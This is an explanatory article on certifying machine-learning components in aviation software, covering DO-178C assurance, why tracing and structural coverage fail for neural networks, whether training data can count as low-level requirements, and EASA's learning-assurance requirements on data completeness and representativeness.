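# Training data as requirements in the aviation certification of machine learning

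## How aviation assures software, and what changes when a function is learned

Software can be used on a commercial aircraft only after its developers have satisfied a certification authority that it does what its written requirements specify and nothing else. Neural networks fit this scheme badly because nobody writes requirements for them at the finest level of detail. Instead, a training program turns examples into a large table of numbers that determines the network's behaviour. Some engineers therefore argue that the training data replace these requirements and that developers should check the data as carefully as they now check requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, also places heavy demands on training data, but it keeps written requirements at system level and above the trained model.

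Whether data can serve as requirements depends on what requirements do in ordinary aviation software. DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) is the standard that governs this software worldwide. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration of the reasoning behind the standard, dates its first version to 1982 and the current one to 2011. DO-178C deals with development assurance, the planned, documented activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. It sets objectives and leaves developers fairly free in how they meet them.

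### From a requirement to tested code

Software that balances the fuel between an aircraft's two wing tanks is an invented example small enough to trace in full.

System engineers, working outside DO-178C, start with a requirement for the whole fuel system that the contents of the two tanks shall not differ by more than 200 kg in flight. The software team takes this requirement as given, and if it is wrong, even flawless code will not correct it. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight-software failures stemmed from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors.

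From the system requirement, the team derives a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. In this example, the software shall switch on the pump in the fuller tank when the measured difference has stayed above 150 kg for ten seconds. Reviewers check that this requirement complies with the system requirement (that acting at 150 kg keeps the difference under 200 kg) and traces to it, and that it is accurate and consistent with the other high-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C never defines "accurate", so much depends on the reviewers' judgement.

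The low-level requirements come next. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes them as detailed enough to write the software from directly. For the fuel function, they might require the software to subtract the smaller reading from the larger ten times a second. Each time, if the result is above 150, the software adds one to a counter; otherwise it sets the counter to zero. When the counter reaches 100, it switches on the pump in the fuller tank. A programmer who knows nothing about aircraft could code that. Reviewers again check that the requirements comply with the level above and are accurate, consistent and traceable.

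Sometimes a designer adds a requirement that has no parent requirement, such as ignoring any fuel reading that jumps by more than 50 kg between two samples. The team must report this "derived" requirement to the safety engineers because it can cause harm that nobody at system level has considered. In this example, the software would treat a sudden, real loss of fuel as a sensor fault.

Developers then write the code and trace each requirement down to the code that implements it, to find any requirements that nobody implemented. They also trace every line of code up to a requirement, which exposes code that nobody asked for.

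Testers work from the requirements, not the code. They feed in ninety-nine successive readings above the limit and expect the pump to stay off, then a hundredth and expect it to start. They also try abnormal inputs, such as a missing reading. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Depending on how critical the software is, the tests must run every statement, or also take every decision both ways, or also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The last criterion is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

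Suppose no test has reached a line that stops both pumps when both gauges read zero. Either the testers forgot a case, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Rushby notes that besides making testing thorough, MC/DC forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because the tests come from the requirements yet must reach every branch. MC/DC also reveals code that can never run as intended.

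### Assurance levels, and the missing failure rate

How much of this work a team must do depends on what would happen if the function failed. Safety engineers judge the worst effect on the aircraft, and the software receives an assurance level from A to E based on that judgment. The rates and counts below come from Rushby. The counts are from DO-178B, the 1992 version, and the current ones differ a little.

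| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margins | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | not given | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | none | 0 |

At the higher levels, people other than the developers must also carry out more of the checks. The scale is based on the principle that worse outcomes must be rarer. One derivation of the figure for catastrophic failures assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which gives about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, it has 100 such conditions. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each may occur at most about once in 10⁹ flight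 hours.

These rates apply to failures of aircraft functions. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to the software itself. Its objectives all concern correctness, and Level A simply has more of them than Level D. Rushby calls this a conundrum: why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? His answer treats assurance as evidence that the software may be perfect, in the sense that it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. In simplified form,

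P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect).

Aviation in effect sets the last term to 1, so its assurance depends entirely on making imperfection unlikely. Nuclear regulators instead assume that the software is imperfect and require extensive random testing to show that it seldom fails. Rushby doubts that DO-178B alone delivers a figure near 10⁻⁹. He roughly estimates that Level A assurance may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴, with the massive testing of whole aircraft contributing much of the rest.

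Confidence in the software therefore comes from the process and its long record of working. Holloway and Graydon looked for the argument that links the objectives to safety and often found none in the text. For instance, DO-178C lists what to show about high-level requirements without explaining why showing it is enough. This omission did little harm while everyone built software in roughly the same way, but it makes replacing a step harder because the standard does not specify what the replacement must achieve.

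### How a network learns its function

Engineers turn to machine learning where they cannot write the function down. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a camera system that spots other aircraft in flight. Physics explains each step of radar detection, from the emitted pulse to the detection itself. A camera image, however, varies with light, weather and background in ways that nobody can practically model, and a trained network often handles such images far better than hand-written rules.

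In supervised training, developers collect many images and people mark the aircraft in each one to produce labelled examples. The network is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be millions or billions. A training program repeatedly runs the network on the examples, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers keep three sets of data separate. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings. They keep the test set entirely out of development so that they can use it to measure generalisation, the network's ability to perform well on new inputs. Gariel and colleagues call the test set the certification set, and want it to come at least from separate flights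 and preferably from an independent party. After training, the weights stay fixed in service. Networks that keep learning in flight raise further problems, which most work on certification leaves aside.

### What breaks

Engineers can still write the high-level requirements at the top of the chain. For the aircraft detector, these could set maximum rates of missed aircraft and false alarms, with stricter limits when the other aircraft is close. Testers can check these requirements much as before.

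One level down, a requirement would have to specify which arrangements of pixels count as an aircraft. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a March 2021 white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, shows why this is difficult, using the example of a pedestrian detector. The paper was produced by DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, and engineers from Airbus, Thales and Safran were among its contributors. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. If the specification uses "person" instead, the dictionary leads to "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches anything a camera can measure. Any definition outside mathematics has this defect to some degree. It is most serious when the word in the specification is furthest from the data available to the system, as it is in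 the tasks for which people want machine learning.

So nobody writes the low-level requirements. The training program goes straight from examples to weights, so tracing fails too. A reviewer can trace the fuel counter's limit of 100 to the ten seconds in the high-level requirement, but can't explain a single weight among millions this way. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, judge it practically impossible to map weights to specific functions of a network.

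To get round the problem, they also propose treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, since it is precise enough to code from. This works at Level D because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements there. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to Level C, where such objectives do apply, and meets the one on compliance with high-level requirements by testing the network. This satisfies the wording of the objective, but it does not seem to restore the main benefit of low-level requirements, which was that a person could read them and notice a mistake before any test was run. That is not possible if the only way to examine the network is to run it.

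A development team could also treat the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows software to have. Dmitriev and colleagues reject this option because the team would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is feasible for a short table of settings but not for a large network.

Structural coverage fails for a different reason, which is that it becomes too easy to achieve. The fuel software takes different paths through its code for different readings, but a network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input exercised all of the code. The tester then has a perfect score after one test but has learned almost nothing about how the network behaves on other images. The score also no longer shows that the requirements are as detailed as the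 code, since the network's behaviour lies in its weights. *Runway Sign Classifier* excludes structural coverage from its scope as unrepresentative. Delseny and colleagues think that measuring coverage by weights instead of lines of code is neither feasible nor useful, because the output depends on the combined effect of all the weights.

Better tracing would not solve another problem. In Rushby's account, DO-178C is a search for software that might be perfect. But a detector trained on examples will miss some aircraft, and its developers know this, so they write the tolerable share of misses into its requirements. The probability that such a component is imperfect is 1, as in the nuclear case, so assurance depends entirely on how often it errs on the inputs it meets in service. Traditional development assurance was not designed to estimate that rate.

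The standards bodies described the gap at about the same time as the DEEL group. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE had set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, and on 30 April 2021 it published its first document, a statement of concerns numbered AIR6988/ER-022. SAE International's public summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, describes the document as an analysis of how and why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE summarized the findings in slides from August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). According to the slides, existing practice assumes that engineers work from knowledge, that people make designs for other people to understand, and that source code traces to functional requirements. Machine learning starts from data, and the machine produces a low-level design that people cannot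 directly understand or trace to the function's purpose.

Both statements are now more than five years old, but the gap they describe has not closed. The committee is writing a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first issue is to cover only supervised networks with fixed weights, up to Level C. The slides gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

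If the low-level requirements are gone, the question is what developers should assure in their place. Gariel and colleagues list what determines a network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network in flight, and the camera image. Much the same training code could produce a detector of aircraft or of runway signs. Unless the initial weights come from earlier training, the training data determine which one it produces, and people choose and label those data. Banks and Ashmore concluded in 2019 that the training data should count as requirements. EASA has since answered differently with learning assurance, an extended form of development assurance in which data are one of several things examined.

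## In what sense training data can be requirements

In the position paper *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call training data "an abstract form of the LLR" (low-level requirements) because the data determine how the trained network behaves.

Banks and Ashmore start from five principles common to standards for safety-related software. Engineers should identify safety requirements at system level, preserve their intent while breaking them down, show that the software satisfies them, control any hazardous behaviour that the software introduces, and build confidence in proportion to the risk. With machine learning, engineers can still identify the system's requirements and match confidence to risk. The other three principles are harder to apply because nobody can write out the exact behaviour, verify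 it fully or predict it well enough to find the hazards. Banks and Ashmore add that if developers could specify the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety application. Whatever replaces the low-level requirements can therefore specify behaviour only in general terms, which is presumably why they use the word "abstract".

### Seven checks become nine areas of confidence

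Banks and Ashmore list seven checks that DO-178C applies to low-level requirements. For each check, they work out what developers would need to be confident about in the training data to achieve the same intent.

| Check on low-level requirements | Matching confidence in the training data |
|---|---|
| They comply with the high-level requirements | The data are sufficient, and address both normal and abnormal conditions |
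| They are accurate and consistent | The data are correct in form and meaning, and do not contradict one another |
| They are compatible with the target computer | The data are compatible with it too |
| They are verifiable | The data are verifiable |
| They conform to standards | The data conform to standards |
| They are traceable | The data relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
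| Their algorithms are correct | The data relate to that intent, contain no bias, and are correct in form and meaning |

The criteria of compatibility with the target computer (the one that runs the network in flight), verifiability and conformity to standards apply to training data as they do to ordinary software. But direct verification may be impossible when the data are meant to convey general behaviour.

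In other areas, reviewers have to assess the collection as a whole. A reviewer can find a mistake in the fuel counter's requirements by reading one sentence, but a collection of recordings can be insufficient or biased even if every recording in it is correct. Banks and Ashmore regard the nine areas as a bare minimum. Each old check matches at least one area, so they dropped none of them, but data can also go wrong in ways that written requirements never did. They mention further concerns, such as where the data came from and how much processing it needed before training.

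### An aircraft that must notice its own landing

Banks and Ashmore's worked example is a fictional medium-sized unmanned aircraft that has to detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. They assume that the strip is too rough for the usual method, a switch on the undercarriage that responds to weight on the wheels. Instead, a neural network receives readings of vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. The high-level requirement is to classify the aircraft's status from these readings as in the air, on approach, landing or landed.

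In ordinary software, the next level down would contain rules about heights, speeds and durations. Here the developers record a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various conditions. Because such flights are expensive, they feed the recordings into a tool that generates a larger, partly synthetic training set.

Reviewers can connect the real recordings to the high-level requirement fairly easily, although they should look closely at outliers. To do the same for the synthetic landings, they need detailed knowledge of both the aircraft and the tool that generated them. If the recorded flights covered only a narrow range of weather, the set is biased and the tool amplifies the bias. Where the data remain sparse, the operator may have to restrict the aircraft's use until someone collects more.

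Banks and Ashmore also think it reasonable to expect the network to cope with one failed sensor, but not with three simultaneous failures. The set should therefore include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while the other readings indicate a landing. Developers will probably have to synthesise most of the failure cases, since flying them could be dangerous.

Training data do behave like low-level requirements in the case of a very smooth landing in wet conditions. Spurious reflections make the altimeter read high, while the accelerometers register almost nothing, so the readings resemble those of an aircraft in the air, but the label is "landing". Reviewers of ordinary requirements look for this kind of conflict, in which two requirements specify different outputs for the same input. As with ordinary requirements, engineers resolve the conflict by going back up a level and redesigning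 the system, perhaps with another sensor.

The failed altimeter example suggests that training data can't capture every requirement. Someone decided that the aircraft must tolerate one failed sensor but need not tolerate three. The training set can illustrate that decision but can't record it, because a set without triple failures looks the same whether the engineers deliberately left them out or forgot them.

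### Requirements, design, or something that has requirements

People who connect data with requirements may mean any of three things:

- The data are the low-level requirements. This is Banks and Ashmore's position.
- The data are part of the design, closer to source code. Developers produce them to satisfy requirements, and a tool turns them into something that runs.
- The data are an object on which developers place requirements, such as which conditions they must cover and how accurate their labels must be.

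The three views classify the same error differently. Suppose the landing network reports "on approach" when the aircraft's wheels are on the ground, because someone mislabelled recordings of that situation. If the data are the low-level requirements, the network met them and the requirements were faulty. If the data resemble source code, the mislabelling is a bug. If the data are an object of requirements, the data set failed its accuracy requirement and should not have been used for training.

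Common descriptions of the field are compatible with all three views. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, contrast functions inferred from data with functions hard-coded from requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

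EASA's work with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning, mostly treats data as having requirements. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is a new edition of their second joint report, which came from a project that ended in May 2021. It summarises the development process from their first report, published in 2020, in which developers create the data sets according to the requirements and a later, independent step verifies that the data correspond to them.

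Other passages come closer to the source-code view. Cima and colleagues write that data as well as code drive the function in machine learning, and they compare the training tools to compilers. If the training program is a compiler, the data are part of what it compiles. They also say the comparison is limited, because the whole training process influences the result, and people don't think of compiling code that way.

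EASA's 2024 concept paper, which sets out the objectives the agency expects to apply to machine learning, is more explicit. It keeps a requirements-based approach at system level and adapts only the design layers that are learned. Developers write requirements for the data and for the AI/ML constituent, which is the bounded part of the system that contains the trained model and its pre- and post-processing. After training, they test the model against written requirements. Some data requirements may be derived, like the fuel system's rule about sudden jumps in a reading, and developers must report these to the safety engineers too. This arrangement assumes that the requirements are separate from the data that must satisfy them.

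### The argument for equating the two

An official preference doesn't show that Banks and Ashmore are wrong. Their case amounts to this argument:

1. Low-level requirements fix the software's behaviour in enough detail for someone to build it.
2. In a learned component, the training data fix the behaviour in this way.
3. Whatever fixes the behaviour in this way deserves the same assurance.

Training data therefore deserve the same assurance as low-level requirements. Few engineers would dispute the description of low-level requirements, which often contain pseudo-code or formulas, but it omits their use in testing. Programmers write code from these requirements, and testers check the code against them.

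### Whether data fix the behaviour

Cima and colleagues show an aircraft-detection network that misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part shaped rather like a traffic cone. The resemblance suggests that the network had learned to associate that shape with helicopters, but only retraining it without the R66 images would show whether it had.

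If that is what happened, every picture of an R66 could still have been labeled correctly. The pictures were consistent with the rule the developers wanted and also with a rule that counts cone-shaped objects as helicopters, and training produced something closer to the second. Any finite set of examples is consistent with more than one rule, whereas two competent programmers working from the low-level requirements for the fuel counter would write programs that switch on the pump at the same moment.

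A defender can reply that the data were incomplete, that written requirements also omit cases, and that the fix is to add cones labelled as "not an aircraft". Cima and colleagues make a similar reply about two other well-known failures: a tank detector, possibly apocryphal, that had learned to recognise the time of day, and a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. They argue that such errors violate the requirements on the data. If the tank detector is to work at any hour, its data should be spread evenly over every combination of time of day and presence or absence of a tank, and the faulty data were not.

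This works well for time of day, which anyone planning the data might put on a list of conditions to vary. It works less well for the cone, because the reviewers would have needed to think of cone-shaped objects as a category worth covering before the mistake appeared, and the list of such categories has no obvious end. Cima and colleagues themselves call an incomplete specification of the operating space one of the most common pitfalls in practice. When a written requirement omits a case, a programmer may notice and ask, whereas the training program fills such a gap without alerting anyone.

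The traffic-detection system in the same report is meant to operate from 300 feet above the ground, where cones may matter little, and its conventional software could suppress detections below a set height. This would probably be effective, but the protection would come from a written requirement on the software around the network, which supports keeping explicit requirements above the trained model. Banks and Ashmore accept that monitors of this kind can contain a network's behaviour, but warn that they could cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

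The second difficulty is that the training data only partly determine how the network behaves. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that the behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. If a developer changes the training program to penalise a missed aircraft ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the same images will produce a different detector. Even with identical settings, two runs that start from different random weights can produce networks that give different outputs for the same new input. EASA therefore has developers write requirements for the choice of model, the learning algorithm, the measure of error and the initial weights, as well as for the data.

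The defence is that low-level requirements also needed a programmer and a compiler to become software, and nobody calls a compiler a requirement. Learning theory gives this reply some support. Cima and colleagues note that mathematical bounds on a network's performance on new inputs usually depend on the data and the class of networks, not on how training picked one network from that class.

The network's structure still matters, because it defines the class of functions the bounds cover. The bounds limit how often a network errs but not which inputs it gets wrong, so two detectors could satisfy the same bound while only one reports traffic cones. Training also differs from compiling, because a compiler must preserve the meaning of a program, whereas a set of labelled images has no agreed meaning for an image outside it.

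Training data therefore only partly determine a network's behaviour. They supply most of what is specific to the task, but the rest of the training set-up determines how the network extends them to new cases. The data are detailed enough to train a network, but a person who has read them all still does not know how the trained network will behave.

### Whether data deserve the same assurance

Suppose that in the landing example, an annotator labels a moment "on approach" when the wheels are already on the ground. If the recording and its label are the requirement, a network that answers "on approach" is correct. The label is a mistake only if there is a further standard that it fails to meet.

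Defenders can reasonably reply that a wrong label is the same kind of error as a wrong low-level requirement, which reviewers find by comparing it with the high-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore include the data's relation to the intent of the high-level requirements among their nine areas to allow the same check on data. If having to be checked against a higher standard disqualified something as a requirement, only the topmost requirement would qualify.

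The high-level requirement is often too coarse to determine the label. In the example, it names "landing" and "landed" without defining when one becomes the other. Annotators need a rule, perhaps that "landed" begins when the aircraft has stayed on the ground for two seconds. In a similar example from the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Because a pedestrian is not a single point, developers have to tell annotators which part of the body to mark, and the suggested rule is to mark the part nearest the roadway.

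These choices can greatly affect results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a medical model whose labels came from three retinal specialists. The researchers kept the same specialists and model but decided the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote, and the model's errors fell by 30 per cent.

EASA likewise expects developers to write, refine and review annotation requirements and to label every data point according to them. These requirements sit between the high-level requirements and the data, where the low-level requirements used to be. They are far less complete than low-level requirements, since they specify how annotators should label an image but not how the network should recognise anything. Still, the labels have to comply with them much as source code has to comply with low-level requirements, so source code is the better comparison for a labelled example.

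The practical conclusion still holds. DO-178C demands assurance for source code as well as for requirements, so data can deserve great care without being requirements. The classification matters more for testing. Written requirements above the data give a team grounds to object when the network reproduces a mistake in the data. The team would have no such grounds if it took the data as the final statement of what the network should do.

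### Two approaches that do not need the equation

The AMLAS method starts with the hazards of the whole system and works down to the learned component. It applies to autonomous systems in general, from cars to medical devices, and gives developers a process for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers first allocate safety requirements to the learned component that do not depend on the technology used to build it. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be that the component shall identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres from it.

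Developers then translate this into explicit, measurable requirements for the model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, for instance, requiring the model to detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, place each specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position, and keep performing across a defined range of lighting and whatever a person's pose. After that, developers derive requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The lighting requirement, for example, means that the data must include samples from all times of day, in sunlight and cloud, under street lamps and by headlights on rural roads. Developers must also justify in writing why such data should be enough to produce a model that meets its safety requirements.

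When requirements are left implicit in training data, an imbalance in the data can go unnoticed. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had excellent reported accuracy, although 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were men. Because hospitals would use the model for women too, Hawkins and colleagues argue that the balance of the sexes in the data should have been an explicit requirement.

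Like Banks and Ashmore, they describe data as encoding the requirements that the model will embody, but they object to relying on that encoding for safety. They say that leaving requirements implicit in data is convenient, but accidents and near-accidents are rare, and developers must still show that the system controls those risks. A network can handle a rare case badly with almost no effect on its average error, so developers need a concrete requirement to test that case against.

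The method has a limit that its authors acknowledge. They think it is very hard to formalise a complete set of concrete safety requirements for a system in an open environment, and they call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down a "semantic gap". An accuracy requirement of 0.93 specifies how often the model must recognise a person but not what a person looks like, which the model still learns from the data.

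Dmitriev and colleagues take a different approach to avoid equating training data with requirements. They propose treating the trained network as the low-level requirements, which depends on training it at system level, before the software process begins. The software team then receives a finished network to implement. This arrangement comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, under which engineers may provide an executable model instead of written low-level requirements. The requirements used to develop the network then count as the high-level requirements, and they remain ordinary text.

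Only nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives apply at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues set two aside, one because it concerns separating software of different levels and the other because it concerns configuration files, which they do not use for the weights. The remaining seven deal with the written high-level requirements or with tests of the finished code. None concerns the quality of the training data, so a team could train on a poor data set and still meet all seven if the network passed its tests. This may be tolerable where a failure has only minor effects.

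For higher levels, Dmitriev and colleagues point to DO-331, which lets developers run a model on test cases as a partial substitute for reviewing it. This does not solve the tracing and coverage problems, and it adds objectives, because developers must then verify that the data sets they use for these tests are correct and complete.

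## What European guidance requires of the data

Aviation engineers usually draw their development process as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole system to its smallest part, and the checks against those requirements run up the right. EASA and Daedalean's 2020 report added a second V to make a W. Developers first build and check a trained network on their own computers, then build and check the version that will fly.

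### The W-shaped process

The example at each step is a hypothetical runway detector, a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. Cima and colleagues describe the process as follows.

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the detector's requirements from those of the aircraft by the ordinary methods of system development.
2. **Data management.** Developers collect images of approaches, label the runway in each one, process the images and divide them into training, validation and test sets, all according to the requirements.
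3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, developers choose the measures of error, the network structures to try, the rule for picking a winner, and the computers and software for training.
4. **Model training.** They train networks and compare them on the validation set until they have a best one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run that one network on the test set to estimate how well it will do on new images and to find where it fails. The failures can then go into the safety assessment.
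6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check the converted network's speed and use of memory, and whether it is still as accurate as before.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data correspond to the requirements and that everyone used them correctly throughout.
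9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the finished system against its requirements, again by ordinary methods.

Cima and colleagues correct the 2020 report on one point, because its wording could suggest that developers may use the test set while choosing between networks. Suppose a team has twenty networks that each miss 2 per cent of runways. On a test set of 1,000 images, each should miss about 20, but the best of the twenty will probably miss only about 12 by luck. A team that picked this network for its test score would think it is much better than it is. Cima and colleagues allow a team to test several networks only under careful control.

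The independent check near the end completes the work that began with data management. A gap discovered that late could mean new flights and new training, so EASA also expects developers to verify the data at every stage of collection and preparation.

EASA defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". After correction, the AI/ML constituent must satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and must generalise and withstand disturbances sufficiently. The specified level of performance is new compared with development assurance, and it allows for a component that will sometimes be wrong.

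### From operating conditions to requirements on data

Aircraft designers have always recorded the conditions in which a system must work. EASA considers this practice too informal for machine learning and wants developers to define an operational domain for the whole system. That domain is too coarse for choosing training images, so developers refine it into an operational design domain (ODD) for the AI/ML constituent. They trace each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one, and add parameters that matter only to the sensor, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration.

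For the runway detector, the operational domain might include approaches in visibility down to 800 metres. If the network performs poorly below 1,500 metres, the developers may set the lower limit of the ODD at 1,500. In exceptional cases, they may make a range wider than the aircraft needs because the additional data improve the network. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another, so the detector might have to handle a low sun only when the air is clear.

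Each range then becomes a requirement on the data. If the detector must work in visibility from 1,500 metres to 10 kilometres, the data sets must cover that range and include the recorded visibility for each approach. Specialists review the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them before collection begins.

EASA suggests that developers could stop refining the ODD once the network meets some of its performance requirements, which means they could narrow the domain until the network passes. This is reasonable if the aircraft can tell when it has left the domain and has another way to find the runway. Otherwise, a narrower domain would improve the test results without making the pilot safer. EASA does ask for requirements on monitoring the ODD and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

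### What developers must do with the data

EASA has developers write data quality requirements before they collect anything. The right-hand column gives invented examples for the runway detector.

| Subject of the requirement | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the intended use and period | Exclude images taken before a runway was widened |
| Origin | Link every image to a flight and a camera |
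| Annotation | Mark the corners of the paved surface, not of the painted lines |
| Accuracy, resolution and format | Record the aircraft's position to within one metre |
| Integrity | Show that no file changed in storage or transmission |
| Completeness and representativeness | Cover all visibilities in the ODD, in realistic proportions |
| Independence of the three sets | Keep all images from one approach in the same set |

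Developers may buy data, use open sources and outsource labelling, but they still have to set the quality requirements that suppliers must meet. If they have too few images of some condition, they can rotate, flip or crop existing ones, or generate synthetic ones. They need to do this carefully, because flipping an image of a runway also reverses its painted number, producing an image that a camera would never capture in flight.

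Cleaning the data can also introduce errors. EASA lets developers keep, limit or remove outliers, depending on the effect on the quality requirements, but it lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" as a source of error. For example, an image almost white with glare may look like a camera fault, but if it shows a real approach into a low sun, deleting it removes the kind of image most needed to train the detector. EASA also lists errors from relying on a single source and from using one camera for development and another in service.

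EASA asks developers to trace each data set back to its source through every intermediate version, and to show that they can reproduce each operation. In DO-178C, traceability leads back to a requirement instead. With EASA's record, an investigator could find out which flight an image came from and who labelled it, but not why the network classified a taxiway as a runway.

For safety-related uses, EASA says that the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets, though it would tolerate some overlap in applications of low criticality. If taken literally, this rule is weak for video, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are different data points but nearly identical, so a network trained on one is barely tested by the other. Gariel and colleagues' demand for separate flights deals with this better. EASA would also like the test set to consist of real data,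 with synthetic data for cases such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits.

### A data set can be representative without being complete

EASA wants developers to pay particular attention to completeness and representativeness in each of the three sets. Completeness is how fully a set covers the ODD, and representativeness is how closely its distribution matches the one encountered in operation. Improving one can worsen the other.

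One method EASA suggests for judging the completeness of data is to divide the space of conditions into boxes and count the data points in each. For example, five conditions might matter to the runway detector: the height of the sun, its direction relative to the runway, the visibility, the amount of water on the runway and the runway's width. Dividing each into ten bands would give 10⁵, or 100,000, boxes.

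If a combination occurs once in 100,000 approaches, the chance that a faithful random sample of 10,000 approaches contains no example of it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

The sample is representative but will probably still lack that combination. The developers would need about 300,000 approaches to have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. Even if all the combinations were equally common, 10,000 approaches would cover fewer than a tenth of them.

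Developers could cover every pair of values with fewer than 150 well-chosen approaches. Two conditions can be chosen from five in ten ways, and each choice has 100 pairs of values, so there are 1,000 pairs in total, and each approach covers ten of them. But covering every pair can miss hazards that need three conditions together. The worst glare, for example, might come from a low sun, straight ahead, reflected off a wet runway. A data set could include a low sun behind the aircraft over a wet runway, a low sun straight ahead over a dry runway, and a high sun straight ahead over a wet runway. It would cover all three pairs but contain no case of the glare.

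A set with one approach for each of the 100,000 combinations is complete at this level of detail, but it gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, which distorts any average taken over the set. Suppose the detector misses the runway on 10 per cent of approaches with glare and on 0.1 per cent of the others, and that glare affects 1 per cent of real approaches. The detector then misses the runway on about 0.2 per cent of real approaches, but on about 2.1 per cent of approaches in a data set where a fifth have glare.

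Developers can correct for this by measuring the error separately in each box and weighting it by how often the box occurs in service. They need to know those frequencies, and EASA lists getting reliable information about distributions within the ODD as one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness. They also need more than one approach per box, because a single success is very weak evidence about the failure rate.

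Developers choose the number of boxes. With twenty bands per condition instead of ten, the 100,000 combinations become 3.2 million, and a data set that looked complete leaves most of them empty. Some boxes can be excluded because the combination can't occur. EASA asks developers to define these infeasible cases, along with several other kinds of data. Nominal data come from ordinary operation. An edge case usually means an extreme value of one condition, and a corner case means extreme values of several at once. Developers also need to define outliers so that the system can detect and manage them.

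A representative sample consists mostly of nominal data, while most of the work of making a data set complete goes into edge and corner cases. Sorting data into these categories can also make the set seem more complete than it is, because an engineer who wrongly declares a corner case infeasible removes it from the count.

### Measuring the two properties

For a single measured condition, EASA points to standard statistical tests of whether a sample fits a distribution. If developers expect 500 approaches in the lowest visibility band, based on weather records, but find 300, a chi-square test will easily detect the shortfall. A data set with no glare can still pass five such tests, one for each condition, because glare depends on three conditions together and each test covers only one.

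Images are harder still because, as EASA notes, nobody can codify every possible background. The 2020 report with Daedalean proposed a "distribution discriminator", a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. Developers verify the function by checking that it returns a high probability for sets that come from that distribution and a low one for sets that do not. None of these images needs labels, so the check takes fairly little work. But developers still need a trustworthy sample of real operations to supply the sets known to belong, and they may not have one before the system enters service.

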